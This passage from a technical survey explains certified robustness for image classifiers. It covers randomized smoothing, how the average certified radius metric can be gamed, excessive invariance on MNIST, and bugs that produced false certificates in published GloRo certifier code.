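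The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. Suppose the certificate may be wrong with probability at most 0.001. If the network gives 100 noisy copies of an image the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 for σ = 0.5. If it gives 100,000 copies the same label, the radius rises to 1.91, but the network must run 100,000 times for a single image. Brau and colleagues count this computation among the main obstacles to using the method.

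### Buying radius with noise

At a given p_A, doubling σ doubles the certified radius. But more noise also obscures the image, so the base classifier is wrong more often and votes less consistently when it is right. Cohen et al.'s results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet show both effects.

| Noise σ | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified at 0.5 (%) | Certified at 1 (%) | Certified at 1.5 (%) | Certified at 2 (%) | Certified at 3 (%) |
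|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

Increasing the noise σ from 0.25 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 23 points and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 11 points, but makes certificates possible at radius 3. The certified accuracies of zero come from the sampling limit and don't mean that the predictions are fragile. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius can't exceed 0.95 even if all 100,000 noisy samples get the same label.

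A better base classifier reduces the loss of accuracy from smoothing. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and co-workers used a diffusion model to denoise each noisy copy of an image before passing it to a strong pretrained classifier. They certified 71 per cent of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and 54 per cent at radius 1, without training either network for robustness. The largest LipNeXt model, a Lipschitz-constrained network, certifies 22.4 per cent at radius 1. Carlini and co-workers' classifier was trained on many additional images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. LipNeXt also needs only one run per image and gives a deterministic guarantee.

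De Bartolomeis and colleagues cite evidence that smoothing can widen the differences in accuracy between classes and that smoothed classifiers are very vulnerable to low-frequency corruptions, which change slowly across an image.

### Smoothing against ℓ∞ attacks

An ℓ2 certificate also covers ℓ∞ perturbations, but the radius shrinks by a factor of √d, where d is the number of input values. An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10, where √d is 55. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values, √d is 388 and the radius is 0.8/255. Certifying an ImageNet classifier at 2/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 3.04, and at that radius the ResNet-50 in the table certifies at most 12 per cent of images.

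Changing the noise distribution doesn't solve the problem. In 2020, Avrim Blum and co-workers proved that if noise guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every possible base classifier, its standard deviation must be of order ε√d in almost every pixel. Aounon Kumar and co-workers found that the certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for a broad class of noise distributions.

The limit arises because tiny changes add up across pixels. With σ = 0.5, shifting one pixel value by 2/255 moves it by only 0.016 standard deviations. Shifting all 150,528 values moves the input by an ℓ2 distance of 6.1 standard deviations, so a base classifier that added up the changes could detect the attack through the noise and reverse its answer. An actual network may not do this, but a certificate based only on vote shares can't rule it out. Some of the missing ℓ∞ certificates may therefore be part of the proof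 gap.

Higher resolution can offset part of the loss. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information. Doubling an image's height and width doubles √d, but averaging each block of four pixels also halves the noise. A higher-resolution image of the same scene is therefore not necessarily harder to certify at a given ℓ∞ radius, as long as the base classifier learns to do that averaging.

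## When certified scores become the target

A classifier that always answers "cat" is stable at every radius, but its certified accuracy is only the fraction of test images that show cats. Researchers often want one number that covers every radius, so many papers on randomized smoothing report the average certified radius over all test inputs, counting wrong predictions as zero. A classifier that is right on only 10 per cent of inputs can still have a high average if its certified radius on those inputs is large enough.

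### Easy inputs and the average radius

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a constant classifier can reach any average, however high. All N noisy copies of an input get the same label. If the certificate may be wrong with probability at most α, the lower bound on the winning label's share is α^(1/N), so the certified radius is

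σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, the share approaches 1 and the radius grows without limit, though very slowly. With the usual 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the radius is 3.8σ. On ten equally common classes with σ = 1, the constant classifier's average radius is 0.38, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary smoothed network on CIFAR-10. To match the best network in Sun and colleagues' comparison, which averages 0.84, it would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies of each image. Increasing σ is much easier. At σ = 10, the constant classifier averages 3.8, because noise never changes its answer. Most comparisons prevent this by holding σ fixed.

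With two equally common classes, the constant classifier is competitive even at small budgets. Sun and colleagues compare it with a steady classifier that correctly labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every input. The first three rows of the table give their results for σ = 1, and the last row follows from the same formulas.

| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier: average radius | Steady classifier: average radius |
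|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking changes twice as the budget grows, and then the constant classifier stays ahead. Yet at a radius of 0.5, the steady classifier has 100 per cent certified accuracy in every row and the constant one has 50 per cent. At a radius of 1.5 and the largest budget, the constant classifier still has 50 per cent and the steady one has 0 per cent. The better choice therefore depends on the radius, which can be seen from certified accuracy at a stated radius but not from the average.

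The average favours easy inputs because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1. For σ = 1, the radius grows at a rate of 2.5 per unit of the winning share when that share is 0.5, and almost 300 when it is 0.999. With 100,000 copies, raising the share on an easy image from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average as raising it on a hard image from 0 to 0.76. The first change corrects nine noisy copies in a thousand, while the second turns a wrong prediction into a correct, certified one.

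This preference matters because researchers have used the average radius to decide which training methods are best. Sun and colleagues found 13 general-purpose smoothing papers at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the network and claimed a record, and seven of those ten based the claim on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

### A record from discarding hard images

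To test how far the preference for easy inputs could go, Sun and colleagues built it into training. They start with ordinary training on noisy images, then make three changes after a warm-up period:

- They discard every training image on which the network labels too few noisy copies correctly.
- They sample the remaining images more often if their estimated certified radius is larger. The estimate uses 16 noisy copies, and an image with all 16 right appears about 1.6 times as often as one at the minimum weight.
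- When the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, they search for other noise of the same length that fools it, and train on that instead.

The recipe set a record for the average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested. The table gives the results for σ = 1. CAT-RS was the previous best method.

| Training method | Average radius | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified at 0.5 (%) | Certified at 1 (%) | Certified at 2 (%) |
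|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noisy images | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 6.0 |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 19.3 |
| Sun and colleagues' recipe | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 20.6 |

The average rose by 58 per cent compared with ordinary noisy training, while standard accuracy fell by 9.5 points. On ImageNet, the recipe achieved between 85 and 97 per cent of the gain that the best earlier methods had made.

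At least part of the gain is real. The certificates are valid, and more than three times as many images have one at a radius of 2. Sun and colleagues themselves say that the field has made progress. Discarding hard images is also not always harmful. At σ = 0.25, that step alone raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 50.0 to 53.7 per cent and left standard accuracy almost unchanged (81.2 per cent instead of 81.3). At σ = 1, it lowered standard accuracy by 4.7 points. Whether the full recipe is an improvement depends on the radius a user needs, so it can't be judged from the average. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that has a high average but never learns some difficult faces.

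The fault here is in the score, and they propose two replacements. If the number of noisy copies and the confidence level are fixed, researchers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing the noise level separately for each. If these settings vary, they should report how the winning share is distributed across the test inputs. One network is better than another if, for every share from 0.5 to 1, it reaches that share on more inputs. Many pairs of networks will have no winner under this rule. For example, the steady classifier leads the constant one up to a share of 0.9, and the constant one leads above it.

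### Certified answers that are provably wrong

Even certified accuracy at a fixed radius can reward mistakes, because it treats the original test image's label as correct for every image within the radius. Suppose a network correctly classifies a 3 and has a certificate at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, and someone redraws the 3 as a 5 without changing any pixel by more than 0.4. The certificate then proves that the network will classify the 5 as a 3. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this failure excessive invariance.

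Such redrawing is often possible on MNIST. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.4 allows new strokes at 40 per cent brightness and lets old ones fade to 60 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program to alter 100 test digits. For each one, it found the closest image of a different digit among slightly rotated and shifted training images, and used that image to guide the changes. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unmodified ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

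| ℓ∞ radius | Successful alterations by the program (%) | Successful alterations by hand (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

They tested the images on a network from earlier work with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, and its labels matched the labellers' 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade images, its labels matched theirs 12 per cent of the time. Both match rates are about what one would expect if the network always gave the original label.

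The handmade images also limit how high certified accuracy ought to be. A classifier that always matched human judgement would change its answer whenever the digit changed, so it couldn't have certificates for those images. Its certified accuracy would be at most about 74 per cent at a radius of 0.3 and 12 per cent at 0.4. These limits are rough, since they come from only 50 digits. Even so, the certified accuracy of 87 per cent at 0.4 is far above the 12 per cent limit. At 0.3, the interval-trained network in Jovanović and colleagues' comparison had 86.8 per cent, which is probably also too high. Beyond some point, a higher certified accuracy on MNIST means more certified mistakes.

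The test set doesn't reveal these mistakes because it contains almost no images like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial problem. The first feature is 1/2 or −1/2, and its sign defines the true class. The second is 1 or −1 and usually matches the class in the cleaned-up data researchers collect, though hardly at all in the wider world. If it matches 99 per cent of the time in the collected data, a classifier that uses only the second feature has about 99 per cent certified accuracy there at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.99. But changing the first feature by slightly more than 0.5 changes the true class without changing the classifier's prediction. They suggest that the number of bright pixels plays a similar role for the digit 8 in MNIST.

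Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended network. Even those trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on the altered images. But the undefended network also did poorly. At a radius of 0.3, its labels matched the labellers' on only a third of the successfully altered images.

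In colour photographs, perturbations within the usual radii probably don't change the true class often. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 can mislead people on CIFAR-10, which is about three times 8/255, the larger of the common benchmark radii. In their ImageNet example, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. Small objects are a harder case because a short perturbation can cover them completely.

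The mathematics of these certificates is correct, so the fault is in the choice of perturbation. A better measure of distance would avoid it, but one is hard to define. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard to construct a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes as it is to construct a perfect classifier. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, any image could be classified correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

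### False certificates from faulty code

A bug in the program that computes a certificate can also make the certificate false. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to obtain false certificates from the published code for GloRo networks. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced these networks in 2021 and trained them with a penalty on predictions that the Lipschitz certificate can't cover.

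The most damaging mistake was in the estimate of each layer's spectral norm. The code used the power method, the same repeated multiplication that Yoshida and Miyato used for their spectral penalty, and rescaled the vector to length 1 after each step. To avoid dividing by zero, it added one billionth to the length before dividing. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but for a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the multiplied vector has a length of one ten-billionth. The divisor is then eleven times too large, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimate of the norm is too low.

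Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an MNIST network that had 98.45 per cent accuracy and no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the true robust accuracy was no more than about 13 per cent.

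The second mistake was that the code ignored every class tied with the winner when looking for its strongest rival. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained and the prediction got a certificate at any radius, although the input lay exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by searching for images that made every score zero. In the third case, weights of about 10⁻³⁸ caused a rounding error that made the Lipschitz constant zero, so every prediction again got a certificate at any radius.

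Even in bug-free code, the power method would be risky because it approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM. At each stage, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below that matrix's spectral norm, then takes further roots to undo the repeated squaring. The table compares the two methods on a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, with the power method starting from the vector (0.6, 0.8).

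| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.995 | 2.001 |

A certificate based on the first estimate, 1.44, would be 39 per cent too large.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code meets its specification. The certifier uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers and tracks any digits it drops. They ran it on three networks trained with the GloRo method and compared its results with those of the original code.

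| Data set and ℓ2 radius | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy, verified code (%) | Difference from original code (points) | Time to bound the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.40 | −0.01 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1 | 79.54 | −0.03 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7 | 35.95 | −0.22 | 19 hours |

The original code was almost exactly right for these normally trained networks, so its mistakes probably didn't inflate published benchmark results much. The mistakes matter when someone has a reason to cheat, such as a developer who publishes a network and advertises its robustness. After the one-off calculation, checking each prediction takes about 8 milliseconds.

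The theorem behind the certificate was sound, but the software was faulty. Verification makes such faults less likely but doesn't rule them out. The new certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices. The certifier still assumes that the network itself computes without rounding. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which trains at reduced precision to save computation, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole process and not just on the final certificate.

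### What a norm-ball certificate is worth

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that even sound certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. A deployed system has no access to the true class, and if the input is already an adversarial example, the certificate applies to the attacker's chosen answer. They also point out that certified radii can help attackers skip the region where no attack will work, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

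Their first argument needs a qualification. If an attacker has changed the answer by moving an input a distance of 0.5, the original input lies 0.5 away and has a different prediction, so no valid certificate at the altered input can reach 0.5. If attackers can't move an input further than 0.5, a certificate of at least 0.5 therefore proves that they haven't changed the answer, although the answer may have been wrong to begin with. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant when the attacker's limit is known. They call the tendency of adversarial examples to have small certificates only a heuristic, but this upper limit on the certificates' size follows from the definition of a certificate.

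Attackers needn't stay within the certified radius. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 doesn't cover changing a single pixel by 9/255, and small-radius certificates generally don't cover rotating the image. Cullen and colleagues worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. They answer the objection that partial security is better than none by arguing that a false sense of security could cancel the benefit. The concern is plausible, but they offer no measurements of how users respond.

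In an earlier paper, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues defend certificates on more modest grounds. They treat stability within a small norm ball as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. A classifier that fails under imperceptible changes is unsafe regardless of what else attackers can do, though one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. They also argue that no one can formally specify which images mean the same thing. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Norm-ball methods can cover some other changes, such as rotations, by bounding the angle.

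Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so it limits total errors without identifying any of them. This partly answers the complaint that a certificate can't identify attacked inputs. However, Mangal and colleagues' proof of the bound assumes that the true class never changes within ε. They call this assumption mild, and it may well be for photographs at 2/255, but Tramèr and colleagues' labellers contradict it for MNIST at 0.3 and 0.4.

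The two papers agree on most of the mathematics but differ over how much a guarantee against small perturbations is worth when real attackers may use large ones, which is again a question about the choice of perturbation. Mangal and colleagues' own examples of physical attacks include patterned eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a vehicle misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A patch that changes 100 pixel values by 0.5 each has an ℓ2 length of 5, well beyond the radii at which the networks described here have useful certified accuracy. Cullen and colleagues are also concerned that users will misunderstand what a certificate covers, but that misunderstanding isn't a fault in the theorem, the software or the score.
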